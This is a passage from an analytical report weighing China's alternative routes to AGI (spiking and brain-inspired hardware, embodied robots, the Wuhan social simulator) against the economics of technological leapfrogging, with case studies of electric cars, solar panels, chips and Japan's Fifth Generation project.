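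Darwin Monkey's most advanced cognitive task, however, is running a language model. Zhejiang University says the computer runs a "brain-inspired" version of DeepSeek that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems, but gives no scores or speeds. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports the developers' statement that it is the first brain-like computer to combine advanced thinking with vision, hearing, language and learning. If the thinking comes from DeepSeek, it is at least as much evidence for language models as for the new hardware.

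### A separate route, or a cheaper way to run language models?

Li Guoqi writes in *Brain Inspired Large Models with Spiking Neural Networks* that the field aims to build computing systems with more general intelligence, and that spiking networks could lead future technology. According to Yicai Global, Xu Bo told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that SpikingBrain was a "non-transformer path". Zhejiang University calls Darwin Monkey a "stepping stone" to AGI.

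Li and Xu are more modest in their technical papers. They recommend SpikingBrain2.0 for reading very long texts and for devices with little power or computing capacity. They describe the project as combining brain-inspired mechanisms with efficient large models, and measure its success mainly by how much of Qwen's ability the model retains.

The results support the modest answer. SpikingBrain predicts the next token, like other language models, and most of its knowledge comes from Qwen. If language models stall because they lack causal reasoning or contact with the physical world, SpikingBrain will stall too. Xu's description is partly fair, since SpikingBrain-7B has no full attention, but the 76-billion-parameter model and SpikingBrain2.0 both retain some. A model that abandons the transformer can still be a language model.

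BrainCog, on-chip learning and brain simulation could still become a separate route. The brain is the only physical system so far shown to have general intelligence on so little power, but that doesn't establish which of its features engineers have to copy. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. Computational neuroscientists in the same article accept the difference but think that studying each can still help us understand the other. Spikes may be essential to intelligence, or they may only be how living cells send signals over long distances with little energy. No spiking system has yet shown a broad ability that ordinary networks lack, which would be the best evidence that spikes matter for more than saving energy.

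### Brain-like AI and foreign chips

Even if brain-inspired AI only makes language models more efficient, it could help China, which has trouble buying the best chips. A model that needs less computation can run on weaker hardware, and neuromorphic chips do not need the most advanced manufacturing. SpikingBrain was also a test of Chinese GPUs. Pan and colleagues trained both models on hundreds of C550 chips from the Shanghai company MetaX, and one training run lasted more than two weeks without interruption.

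The C550 came fairly close to older Nvidia chips. It used 23.4% of its theoretical computing capacity during training, compared with 25.8% for Nvidia's A800. In a separate speed test it reached 77% to 93% of the throughput of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, and did best on longer texts. The researchers had to use old versions of standard software because newer ones were incompatible with the MetaX system. These results show that a Chinese laboratory can convert and extend a language model on Chinese-designed GPUs. They are weaker evidence that it could train a leading model from scratch, which takes far more computation.

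The team still used Nvidia H100s for the measurements behind the "100 times" claim and Nvidia A100s to train SpikingBrain2.0. It says most work on language models relies on GPUs because neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available. The energy savings therefore depend on chips that China would first have to design and manufacture in large numbers.

The Darwin computers depend on foreign companies in other ways. Ma and colleagues designed Darwin3 for a 22-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, and tested it on a board with a programmable chip from Xilinx, another American company. Zhejiang University says the larger system used domestic wafer manufacturing, but the system's neurons are in the Darwin3 chips. Chinese factories already make chips of roughly this generation, so the university could probably move production to China, though it would have to adapt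 the design.

The design software may be harder to replace. Zhu and colleagues used some of their own tools for DarwinWafer, including one that plans the connections between the chips and the wafer. They also relied on programs from the American companies Synopsys, Cadence and Keysight for circuit design and simulation.

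## The embodied route: intelligence learned by robots

The overtaking argument looks strongest for the embodied route. If general intelligence has to come from acting in the physical world, China would seem to have a head start, because it makes most of the world's humanoid robots. The strength of the argument depends on how much a body contributes to intelligence and how much of a robot's intelligence comes from a large model.

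### Why a body might matter

Some Chinese scientists claim that a machine cannot become generally intelligent without a body. Hannas and colleagues quote Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University, who say that large models' lack of physical interaction "has become a bottleneck on the path to AGI". *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and to Rodney Brooks and other roboticists in the 1980s.

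The main argument is that action lets a learner test its guesses. Someone who only watches recordings of a room may notice that the light comes on whenever a person walks in, but someone who can press the switch soon learns what turns it on. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an object missing from a system's training data. A system trained only on a fixed set of images will often fail to recognise it, while a robot can handle the object and adjust.

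This strong claim is hard to defend if AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks. Language models have already proved major theorems without a body. People who have never been able to move their limbs can still learn to reason and do mathematics, although they do see, hear and influence the people around them. Wang Yequan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Sun Aixin of Nanyang Technological University suggest that the definition of AGI might include having a body. That definition would make the claim true, but it would not help predict who will first build a machine that can do most scientific or office work.

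A weaker claim is that robots can supply data that text lacks. Few people write down how hard they grip a wet glass, or how a drawer feels just before it jams. Hannas and colleagues add that robots could each learn from a different part of the world and share what they learn, and that contact with reality should make them less prone to hallucinate.

The weaker claim is much more plausible, but it does not require a new kind of AI, because a large model could also learn from robots' experience. Alibaba's chief executive expects future models to interact continuously with the real world and improve from the results until they surpass people. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads a Shanghai research institute, has called embodied AGI "the next step of large language models". If they are right, the embodied route extends the large-model route rather than replacing it.

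### From camera image to movement

Most leading robot models are "vision-language-action" models. Developers take a pretrained vision-language model and train it further to control a robot, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains. Google DeepMind pioneered the method with RT-2. One of the most widely used models is π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence.

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a mug on a coaster. Going by the main stages that *AdaVLA* (2026) describes, the model controlling the arm would handle the request roughly as follows.

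1. Speech-recognition software turns the spoken instruction into text.
2. The robot sends the model this text, the latest images from its cameras and the current positions of its joints and gripper.
3. The pretrained vision-language model processes all of this in a single pass. In the π0 family this is PaliGemma, a Google model. It had learned what mugs look like, and what the word "mug" refers to, before it ever controlled a robot.
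4. A smaller network, the "action expert", receives the vision-language model's internal results and a set of random numbers. Over several rounds it turns the random numbers into a "chunk" of movements, a short sequence of commands for every joint.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The fourth step uses a technique called flow matching. During training, the developers mix each correct movement with random noise:

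x(k) = k × noise + (1 − k) × movement

x is pure noise when k is 1 and the finished movement when k is 0. The network learns which way to change x at each point in between, given the images and the instruction. If the noise for one joint is −0.6 and the correct value is 0.4, an ideal network would add 0.1 in each of ten rounds. A real network has no access to the correct value, so it estimates the direction again in every round. A chunk of 50 commands for an arm with seven joints and a gripper contains 400 such numbers, which the network adjusts together.

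This repetition takes time. In *AdaVLA*'s measurements, ten rounds of the action expert took almost twice as long as the vision-language model's single pass. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's most recent movements instead of random noise.

A general-purpose language model can also control a robot more directly, by choosing among skills that the robot has already learned, writing control code, or directing a smaller model that handles the movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks in a simulated household competition. The agent could solve some tasks that the paper's own robot model could not.

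Chinese robots also rely on large models. *Embodied AI*, by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a team of humanoid robots from the Shenzhen company UBTech that worked in a Zeekr car factory in March 2025. The robots ran on a reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1. According to the paper, embodied systems typically use a language model for reasoning and add vision and action to it.

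### How much could 10,000 robots teach?

Hannas and colleagues list data as one of the theoretical advantages of embodied AI, since only the size and variety of the world limit what a robot can experience. In practice the number of robots matters too. Beijing's city government plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots by 2027. If each worked eight hours a day for 250 days a year, they would produce:

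10,000 × 8 × 250 = 20 million robot-hours a year

A person awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by age 18, so twenty million hours a year is about 190 childhoods of experience.

Most of those hours would be repetitive, though. A robot that lifts the same kind of box every 30 seconds does so 960 times a shift and 240,000 times a year, and a model learns little from the lifts after the first few thousand. The recordings also need labels. A robot can log its movements automatically, but someone or something has to record what task it was attempting and whether it succeeded.

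Sharing data is even harder. Developers struggle to combine datasets because robots have few common standards for hardware or software, according to *Embodied AI*, a study from the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026). Zheng and colleagues say that Chinese companies and institutions keep their data to themselves. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer count China's many factories as an advantage but say that developers often cannot get the data. They add that some industry leaders have asked the government to open datasets held by its agencies and state-owned companies.

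Nobody has published the proportion of robot data that is useful, so the following fractions are only illustrative. Suppose that 10% of the hours show something new, a quarter of those have usable labels, and companies share a fifth of what remains:

20 million × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 100,000 hours

That is about one childhood's worth of data, or what 50 robots record in a year. A company could use all of its own data but no one else's. On these assumptions, 50 robots doing varied and well-labelled tasks for a shared dataset would be as useful as 10,000 robots in ordinary jobs.

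Chinese developers are already building places to collect such data. The Shanghai company AgiBot runs dedicated facilities, and in March 2025 it and its partners set up a centre in Wuhan that they said would be China's largest. A national humanoid robot centre in Shanghai aimed to collect 10 million entries by the end of that year, or about 83,000 hours if an entry lasts 30 seconds. These projects may contribute more to robot intelligence than much larger numbers of robots in factories, but they are expensive, because each hour of data takes an hour of work if a person has to steer the robot.

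Simulation is cheaper than collecting data with physical robots. Galbot, a Beijing robot company, used Nvidia software to generate a large set of simulated hand grasps, and the robot maker Unitree uses another Nvidia program to train complex movements. But simulation needs computing power and reproduces contact between objects imperfectly. Developers also use videos of people at work, which laboratories can obtain even if they own few robots.

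### China's strength in making robots

China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, which Chang and colleagues put at about 90% of world production. A chart in the same study shows China with more than 80% of installations. By both measures, China leads a very small market by a wide margin. The study gives two figures for China's production of industrial robots in 2025, 556,000 and 773,074. The lower one comes from an article published that August, so it can't cover the whole year. By the higher figure, China made about 60 industrial robots for every humanoid.

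Much of the advantage comes from electric cars, whose makers already buy batteries, cameras and laser sensors in bulk. China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. Unitree's G1 costs about €11,650, compared with about €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and at least €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

China's supply chain still has gaps. German and Japanese companies provide 90% of the specialized ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. In November 2025, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer also found that China depended heavily on Western force sensors. Five months later, however, Chang and colleagues listed a Chinese supplier with more than 70% of the market for one important type of force sensor, so China may close some hardware gaps quickly.

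China depends more heavily on foreign technology for the robot's brain. Most major Chinese robot companies use Nvidia's chips or software, and Unitree, UBTech, AgiBot, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer. American export controls have concentrated on data-centre chips, but Chang and colleagues warn that they could extend to robot chips as those become more powerful. They also say that China still looks to American research for breakthroughs in robot intelligence.

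The robots are not very capable yet. UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. Many of the machines that dance or kickbox in company videos follow a program or a human operator. Most humanoids at work do limited tasks in small trials.

They are also too expensive. A Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. Guotai Securities estimates that the price has to fall to 160,000 yuan, twice a worker's annual cost of 80,000, for a buyer to recover the money in two years. That assumes one robot replaces one worker. A robot that did half a worker's job would have to cost no more than 80,000 yuan, unless it worked longer hours.

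### Policy, targets and overcapacity

Chinese governments have supported embodied AI with increasing urgency since 2023.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The industry ministry calls for a humanoid "brain" based on large AI models |
| October 2024 | A national standards body publishes grades of embodied intelligence, with AGI as the highest |
| February 2025 | Beijing's plan for 2025–2027 calls for some 10,000 robots, more than 100 key technologies and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) |
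| March 2025 | The premier's annual work report mentions embodied intelligence for the first time |
| August 2025 | Shanghai adopts a plan to 2028 for better robot models and "internationally leading products" |
| October 2025 | The Party's Central Committee selects the field for faster development |
| 2026 | The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 makes it a leading new industry |

The ministry's first item shows that the policy is far from a bet against large models. Most of the targets concern products, factories and adoption. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer identify five aims: economic growth, care for an ageing population, military strength, influence over other countries' economies, and AGI. As evidence of the AGI aim, they cite the views of leading scholars and a report co-written by a research body under the industry ministry. One of the scholars, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, thinks that AI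 needs a body to match the full range of human abilities, but also that language models have laid a crucial foundation for AGI.

Funding is substantial, though much of it also covers other technologies. Beijing has a 15-year, 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics, and a national venture fund is to direct a trillion yuan to robotics and other new technologies over 20 years. Some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects.

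Local support can also have little to do with improving AI. For *China's Diverging AI Path*, Stokols visited a district of Beijing that has fitted road junctions with sensors to guide self-driving cars. The sensors are expensive, and the cars have to work elsewhere without them. A former planner for Baidu told him that the district wanted to subsidise the company but could not buy its cars, so it bought software and computing equipment instead.

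About 150 Chinese companies make humanoid robots, and many of them are losing money in a price war. An official at China's main planning agency has warned that overcrowding could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer see a parallel with electric cars, where competition between provinces wasted enormous sums but eventually produced strong companies and real advances. The same could happen with robots, but electric-car makers could sell their product while they improved it, and most humanoid makers do not yet have a useful product to sell.

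### The Wuhan social simulator

Chinese authors also use "embodied" for agents in virtual worlds, so this route includes a simulation of a city. Peking University's AI institute in Wuhan, founded in November 2022, runs the Large Social Simulator on Zhu Songchun's principles. The CSET study of Wuhan describes the simulator as a test bed in which AI would help to govern a city, learn from the people in it and develop into AGI.

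Much less than that has been shown to exist. Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, said in June 2024 that its "basic platform" was complete, four months before the launch of version 1.0. In March 2025 a BIGAI researcher described a virtual society of millions of people for predicting the long-term effects of policies. Both descriptions come from the developers. Zhu said the simulator "will" manage large cities and monitor population movements, and the national rollout was a plan. CSET's account does not compare the simulator's predictions with what people in Wuhan later did.

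Wuhan has working AI infrastructure. Its AI computing centre had reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024, and it hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. But a computing centre that runs a large model is part of the existing route. The simulator draws on data about real people and public services, but its agents act in a virtual environment. If the designers have misunderstood how people behave, the agents may learn the mistake, a problem that contact with the real world was meant to solve.

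### Chinese and American models on the same tests

Researchers have compared Chinese and American robot models on several shared tests in 2026, with conflicting results.

| Test | Best American result | Best Chinese result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge, January | π0.5, lower than Spirit v1.5 | Spirit v1.5, 50.3% success |
| RoboArena, June | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, 1,881 points | Spirit v1.6, 1,924 points |
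| RoboDojo, simulation, July | π0.5, 6.9% success | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, 8.8% success |
| RoboDojo, real robots, July | π0.5, 12.8% success | InternVLA-A1, 7.2% success |
| RoboColosseum, low-cost arm, autumn | GR00T N1.7, 82.4% success | G0.5, 40.0% success |
| RoboColosseum, research arm, autumn | π0.5, 84.0% success | LingBot-VLA v2, 40.8% success |

Spirit AI, a start-up in Hangzhou, got the best publicity. Its Spirit v1.5 took first place on RoboChallenge, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced that test in *RoboChallenge*, and most of them work for Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company. The next version's success is harder to attribute to a home advantage. Spirit v1.6 narrowly beat Nvidia on RoboArena, which Nvidia had helped to create, according to The Star's *A Chinese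 robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026). It led by 43 points, which means winning about 56% of direct comparisons if the points work like chess ratings.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such rankings. On its 18 real-world tasks, Spirit v1.5 succeeded in one of 180 attempts, while π0.5, which it had beaten on RoboChallenge, succeeded in 23 and came first. Chen and colleagues trained each model themselves, once for each type of robot, and Spirit may be capable of better results than they obtained. Most of them work at Chinese universities, so bias against Chinese models is unlikely to explain the result. InternVLA-A1, the best Chinese model, succeeded 13 times. Skilled people operating the same robots by remote control succeeded every time.

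The most recent results come from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five robot models, two of them Chinese, in September and October. In one part of the study, each model learned every task from the same 100 demonstrations and then made 25 attempts. The American models led on both single-armed robots, and π0.5 also led on a two-armed robot, with 93.6% success. On that robot, G0.5 opened a drawer and operated a microwave in every attempt, but stacked cups only 20% of the time. None of the models completed any task on a humanoid. Spirit v1.6 was not tested, so the results do not prove that every leading Chinese model is behind. But newer Chinese models still trailed π0.5, which dates from 2025.

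In the other part of the study, the models attempted unfamiliar tasks in homes, offices, factories and other everyday places without extra training. Nguyen and colleagues included three general-purpose American models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The general-purpose models got further than specialised robot models in 394 of 901 direct comparisons, got less far in 265, and tied in the rest. Claude and GPT-6 Astra did better than the robot models on average, while Grok did worse.

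All the systems were unreliable. None completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category, and the overall success rate on the hardest tasks was 0.4%. But two models built mainly for other work were already better at unfamiliar physical tasks than models designed for robots, which counts against the idea that AI trained on robot experience will surpass language models.

### Does a lead in robots mean a lead towards AGI?

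So far, robotics has not given China a separate route to general intelligence. China leads in making robot bodies, but the general knowledge in a robot model comes mostly from a pretrained vision-language model. A company with a better large model can therefore build a better robot model and buy the body. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, tested American models on a Chinese humanoid, the Unitree G1.

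Zheng and colleagues use the phrase "overtaking on the curve" for embodied intelligence itself and do not predict that China will reach AGI first. They hope that better research will help China overtake and lead the world in this field. They acknowledge that China has few major original achievements in the underlying models and lags well behind in basic theory and core algorithms. Their main example of Chinese innovation is DeepSeek, which develops language models, and they think combining such models with embodied AI is an effective way towards general AI.

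China's factories could still become an advantage if robots improve enough to work in large numbers. The companies that deploy them would collect experience that foreign laboratories could not easily buy. Chinese regulators already require Tesla to store data from its Chinese operations in China. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer say that Beijing could gain a decisive edge if embodied AI is the key to AGI.

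Little evidence supports that condition. The 2026 tests measured whether robots could stack bowls or close a laptop, and success at such tasks would show only that robot data makes better robots. To support the larger claim, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with robot experience and one without, and find that the first was also better at science, planning or mathematics.

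## When a change of technology lets a follower overtake

Even if one of these routes led to AGI, China would overtake only if the change of route also cancelled the American lead, which is the argument's third premise. Economists call this kind of overtaking leapfrogging, and they have worked out when it can happen.

### Why a leader may keep the old technology

Experience makes a leading country better at what it does, so it is puzzling that leaders ever fall behind. In 1700 Dutch income per head was about 50% higher than British, but by 1820 Britain was 13% ahead. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) argue that the Dutch were doing well from shipping, banking and trade, and saw little to gain from cotton spinning. The poorer English took it up and found that it had far more potential.

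Their model has two countries that grow food and manufacture goods. The more a country manufactures with a given technology, the more each worker produces, though the gains shrink over time. Know-how spreads between firms in the same country but not across the border, so in ordinary times the leader pulls further ahead. Then a new technology arrives that nobody has experience with.

Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 10 units a day with the old technology and would make 8 with the new one. A worker in the follower country makes 6 with the old and would make 8 with the new. Wages are 100 a day in the leading country and 70 in the follower.

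| | Units per worker per day | Daily wage | Labour cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, old technology | 10 | 100 | 10.00 |
| Leader, new technology | 8 | 100 | 12.50 |
| Follower, old technology | 6 | 70 | 11.67 |
| Follower, new technology | 8 | 70 | 8.75 |
| Follower, new technology, after learning | 15 | 100 | 6.67 |

Switching to the new technology would raise the leader's costs by a quarter, so its firms keep the old one. The follower's firms could not compete using the old technology, but they undercut the leader using the new one. They learn more as they sell more, until each worker makes 15 units. By then they are cheaper than the leader's firms even if their wages have risen to 100.

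The follower needs low wages because 8 units is still fewer than 10. If it also paid 100, its goods would cost 12.50 each, so it would sell nothing abroad and have less chance to learn. With these figures, its wage has to be below 80.

Brezis and colleagues give four conditions for leapfrogging, and changing the example shows why each is necessary.

- **The cost gap is wide.** If the follower paid 90, its goods would cost 11.25 and the leader would keep the market.
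- **The new technology looks worse to the experienced leader.** If it gave everyone 11 units from the first day, the leader would switch too.
- **Old experience is of little use in the new technology.** If the leader's engineers could apply what they knew and start at 12, they would also switch immediately.
- **The new technology is much better in the end.** If it never got beyond 9 units, the follower would gain some business but would not overtake in productivity.

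A far-sighted firm in the leading country still has no reason to go first. Its rivals would soon pick up whatever it learned, so it does better to wait until they have made the new technology cheap. Every firm reasons the same way, so none of them switches. A well-informed government could solve this by paying firms to switch early. Firms are also less likely to wait if they can keep what they learn to themselves, though a dominant company may then hesitate because a new product would reduce its profits from the old one.

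The model shows how a leader can lose its place, but not how often that happens. In 1993 Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, but it never did.

### Windows of opportunity

In 1988, Carlota Perez and Luc Soete described the follower's chance as a "window of opportunity", a period when an industry is easier to enter. Keun Lee (2019), an economist at Seoul National University, sets out their reasons in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*. Nobody has yet built specialised equipment for the new product, so everyone produces in small quantities and large companies have no advantage of scale. No company dominates the technology, so newcomers with skilled people can acquire the knowledge. Established companies also have money tied up in the old technology.

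In 2001, Lee and Chaisung Lim distinguished three ways of catching up. A path-following company buys old technology cheaply and goes through the same stages as the leader. A stage-skipping company stays on the leader's path but jumps to the latest generation. A path-creating company adopts an emerging technology before the leader does, and only path-creating corresponds to changing lanes.

Followers can also overtake without switching to a different kind of technology. The Korean steelmaker POSCO began with mature Japanese technology, bought the most modern equipment cheaply during the recession of the 1980s, and in the late 1990s outperformed Nippon Steel, the company that had taught it.

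Lee warns that path-creating requires existing technological skill and carries two risks. The company may choose the wrong technology, or find no market for the right one. High-definition television shows the first risk. Japanese manufacturers led in an analogue version, which they promoted in Seoul during the 1988 Olympics. Korea set up a committee of 17 companies, universities and institutes to develop its own sets. In 1990 an American company, GI, demonstrated that digital television was possible, and the Koreans switched to digital. They assigned different companies to follow different candidate standards, so that one would be ready whichever standard won. Lee, Lim and Song (2004), in *Emerging Digital Technology as a Window of Opportunity and Technological Leapfrogging*, conclude that watching the standards closely made a wrong choice less likely. Japan's government tried to move to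 digital in 1994, but companies that had invested heavily in analogue resisted.

Japan had moved first and chosen the wrong technology. The Koreans moved quickly into digital television once an American company had shown that it worked. Lee's other cases are similar. Korea's digital mobile phones used a technology from the American company Qualcomm, and the furnace that helped Japanese steelmakers pass American ones was an Austrian invention. In each case, the follower adopted a technology that someone else had developed, and did so sooner than the leader.

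### Electric cars

Electric cars are the best Chinese example of leapfrogging. The government began a research programme for them in 2001. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, Chinese companies were not far behind the Japanese and American pioneers at the time. The government later committed to purely electric drive.

The first attempt to create a market went badly. A programme launched in 2009 was meant to put 1,000 vehicles on the road in each of a growing number of cities, and the government expected total sales of more than 100,000 by 2012. At the end of that year there were about 23,000 in public fleets and 4,400 privately owned. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) cautioned that sales targets could lock China into inferior technology, and pointed to the troubles of the country's solar industry.

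An electric car still cost two to three times as much as a comparable petrol car, so cheap labour alone could not have made it competitive. National and local subsidies covered almost half the price, and cities such as Beijing made it easier to get a number plate for an electric car. Annual sales rose from 18,000 to 330,000 in two years. There was also large-scale fraud. In 2016 investigators exposed five bus makers that had invented sales to collect subsidies. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has estimated total government support from 2009 to 2023 at about $231 billion. Most of it went to buyers through rebates and tax exemptions, and far less went to developing the cars.

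By 2022 six of the world's ten best-selling makers of "new energy vehicles", a category that includes plug-in hybrids, were Chinese. China had aimed for such vehicles to reach a 50% share by 2035. In December 2023 Miao Wei, the former industry minister, expected China to reach that share by 2026 at the latest, as Xu (2023) reports in *Half of Cars on China's Roads May Be NEVs 10 Years Earlier*.

Miao took his degree in combustion engines and ran the carmaker Dongfeng before entering government, according to *Chinese Auto Industry's Clean Future* (Hu, Wang and Qin, 2024). In the 2022 speech reported by Laoyaoba, he listed changing lanes as one of several lessons, along with the state's ability to concentrate resources, persistence with a single plan, and innovation led by companies. *The Second Half of the Auto Industry Battle* (Qin and Wang, 2024) reports his view that China led the "first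 half" but could still lose its lead.

ChinaTalk's *The Rise of China's Electric Vehicle Industry* (2026) gives Beijing less credit, attributing the industry's success mainly to entrepreneurs and local officials who worked around central regulations and the big state-owned companies.

On either account, the case fits the model well. Electric cars looked worse to the leading carmakers, and subsidies made up for any shortfall in the cost gap. Much of the leaders' experience also lost its value, because a battery car has no engine or gearbox. China had supported its petrol-car industry for some forty years without producing an internationally competitive brand. Western and Japanese carmakers still knew a great deal about bodies, brakes and safety, but so did the Chinese companies that had been making cars in partnership with them.

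### Solar panels

The Georgetown analysts' comparison with solar panels is weaker, because China did not switch to a new technology. Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated the silicon solar cell in 1954, and most panels still use silicon. Chinese companies entered the business in the early 2000s, when German subsidies were creating a large market. They bought foreign equipment and hired people who had trained abroad, which in Lee's terms is path-following or stage-skipping.

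Chinese manufacturers lowered the cost of solar panels. CKGSB attributes China's success to a complete supply chain and industrial-scale production, as well as better cells. The International Energy Agency calculated in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in new solar manufacturing since 2011, ten times as much as Europe. The business was hard even for leading firms. The main subsidiary of Suntech, then one of the world's largest manufacturers, went bankrupt in 2013.

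The American company Solyndra made tube-shaped solar panels from a thin film of materials other than silicon. This looked like a good bet while silicon was expensive, and the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to the company. Then the prices of silicon and Chinese panels collapsed, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. China, which had scaled up the established silicon technology, beat a company that had bet on a different one. If AI follows the same pattern, whoever is best at scaling will have the advantage.

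### Semiconductors

China has spent heavily on semiconductors with much less success. Its main national investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or some $95 billion in total. The government had hoped that domestic production would meet 70% of the country's demand for chips by 2025, but in 2021 it met about 17%.

The clearest attempt to overtake quickly was HSMC, a company that investors founded in Wuhan in 2017. It planned to spend 128 billion yuan and go almost straight to advanced chips, but it ran out of money, and the local government took it over in 2020 before it had made any chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, advanced more gradually. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor that SMIC had made by a 7-nanometre process, about five years after Taiwan's TSMC began mass production at that level.

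Advanced chips meet few of the conditions for leapfrogging. Chip factories spend little on wages compared with machines, so cheap labour hardly helps. Each generation of chips builds on the one before, so experience with older generations is very valuable. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, and it cannot export them to China. Newcomers have overtaken the leaders in memory chips, as Japanese companies did in the 1980s and Korean companies did in the 1990s, but they did it by investing during downturns while the leaders held back.

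China has done better with silicon carbide, a material for chips that handle high power. Electric cars created a new market for it, and by 2024 two Chinese companies supplied about a third of the world's silicon carbide wafers. The American pioneer, Wolfspeed, filed for bankruptcy in 2025. But here too China scaled up production of a material that others had already developed.

Export controls may also have created an opening for China. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) observes that Chinese policymakers now have more reason to pursue a fully self-reliant supply chain. In the model, a follower whose goods are worse and costlier sells nothing and so gains no experience. But if Chinese customers can't buy the best foreign chips, Chinese factories can sell them inferior ones and learn from making them. That may help China catch up, but it would still be pursuing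 the same technology as the leader.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest precedent for the AGI argument, because the government of a country behind in computing bet on a different route to machine intelligence. Japan's trade and industry ministry launched the project in 1982, when American companies, above all IBM, dominated the industry. The ministry spent more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million, on it over ten years.

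The project's Japanese researchers planned computers based on logic, which would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules and would eventually understand speech, translate and give expert advice. These computers would use many processors at once, whereas a conventional computer follows instructions one after another. The researchers measured speed in logical inferences per second and aimed for at least 100 million.

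Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan could take the lead in computing. The US Defense Department started its own programme that year and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. This response does not fit the leapfrogging model, which requires the leader not to react.

The engineers built their machines, the largest with 512 processors, and roughly met the speed target. But the computers did not become intelligent, and few people wanted them. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so fast that a standard workstation could do much of the same work more cheaply. Writing enough rules to cover everyday knowledge was also far harder than the planners had hoped. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

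The project failed as a plan for overtaking because the new technology never became better than the old. It was still a defensible hedge, since forty million dollars a year was a modest price for a chance to lead the next era of computing, and it trained many researchers.

### Making a known product and finding an unknown one

| | Wide cost gap | Looked worse to the leader | Old experience of little use | Better in the end |
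|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Yes, with subsidies | Yes | Largely | Yes, in China |
| Solar panels | Yes | No new technology | No | Same technology, made cheaper |
| Advanced chips | Small | No | No | No rival technology has proved better |
| Fifth Generation | Small | Not clearly | No | No |

Both of China's successes in this table began with a product that already worked. Electric cars were on the road in the 1890s, and Sony was selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Engineers who scale up such a product can measure progress by its price and learn from every unit they sell. Public money helps by paying for factories and subsidizing purchases.

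None of this applies to a route nobody has found yet. In the worked example, the new technology gave 8 units on its first day, which was enough for a low-wage country to start selling. An undiscovered route to AGI gives nothing, and low costs or subsidies can't give a country experience with a method that doesn't exist.

However, the country that makes the discovery may not benefit most from it. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced much of the field that such networks worked. Google bought its three creators' company a few months later, and American companies did most of the scaling that followed. China could likewise gain from a method that somebody else discovered if it scaled it up faster. As with electric cars, this would depend on the established companies, here the American ones, being slow to switch.

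## Is China better placed than the United States to change route?

The fourth premise is that China is already ahead on the new route, or would take it sooner than the United States. Four things seem to support this: state plans that name several routes to AGI, institutes that work on those routes, long-term public funding, and an American industry that has bet almost everything on language models.

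### State plans for several routes

The breadth of China's AI research goes back to the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan listed eight "basic theories" to develop: big data, sensing across media, human-machine hybrids, swarms, autonomous control, advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The government hoped that the last three might bring "paradigmatic change". It also promised to support highly original research "where there is no consensus".

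Language models hardly existed when the plan was issued, so it was not a hedge against them. Google engineers published the transformer that same year. The plan's breadth also did not help China find the winning approach first. The plan called for better understanding of natural language, but an American company turned the transformer into ChatGPT.

Beijing's measures of May 2023 are more informative because they came half a year after ChatGPT. Hannas and colleagues report that the item on "exploring new paths" names other routes and also calls for a unified theoretical framework, standards for rating and testing, and programming languages. Zhu Songchun's institute, BIGAI, was working on all three through the CUV framework, the Tong test and TongPL. The city may therefore have been endorsing a programme it already supported rather than searching widely for new ones.

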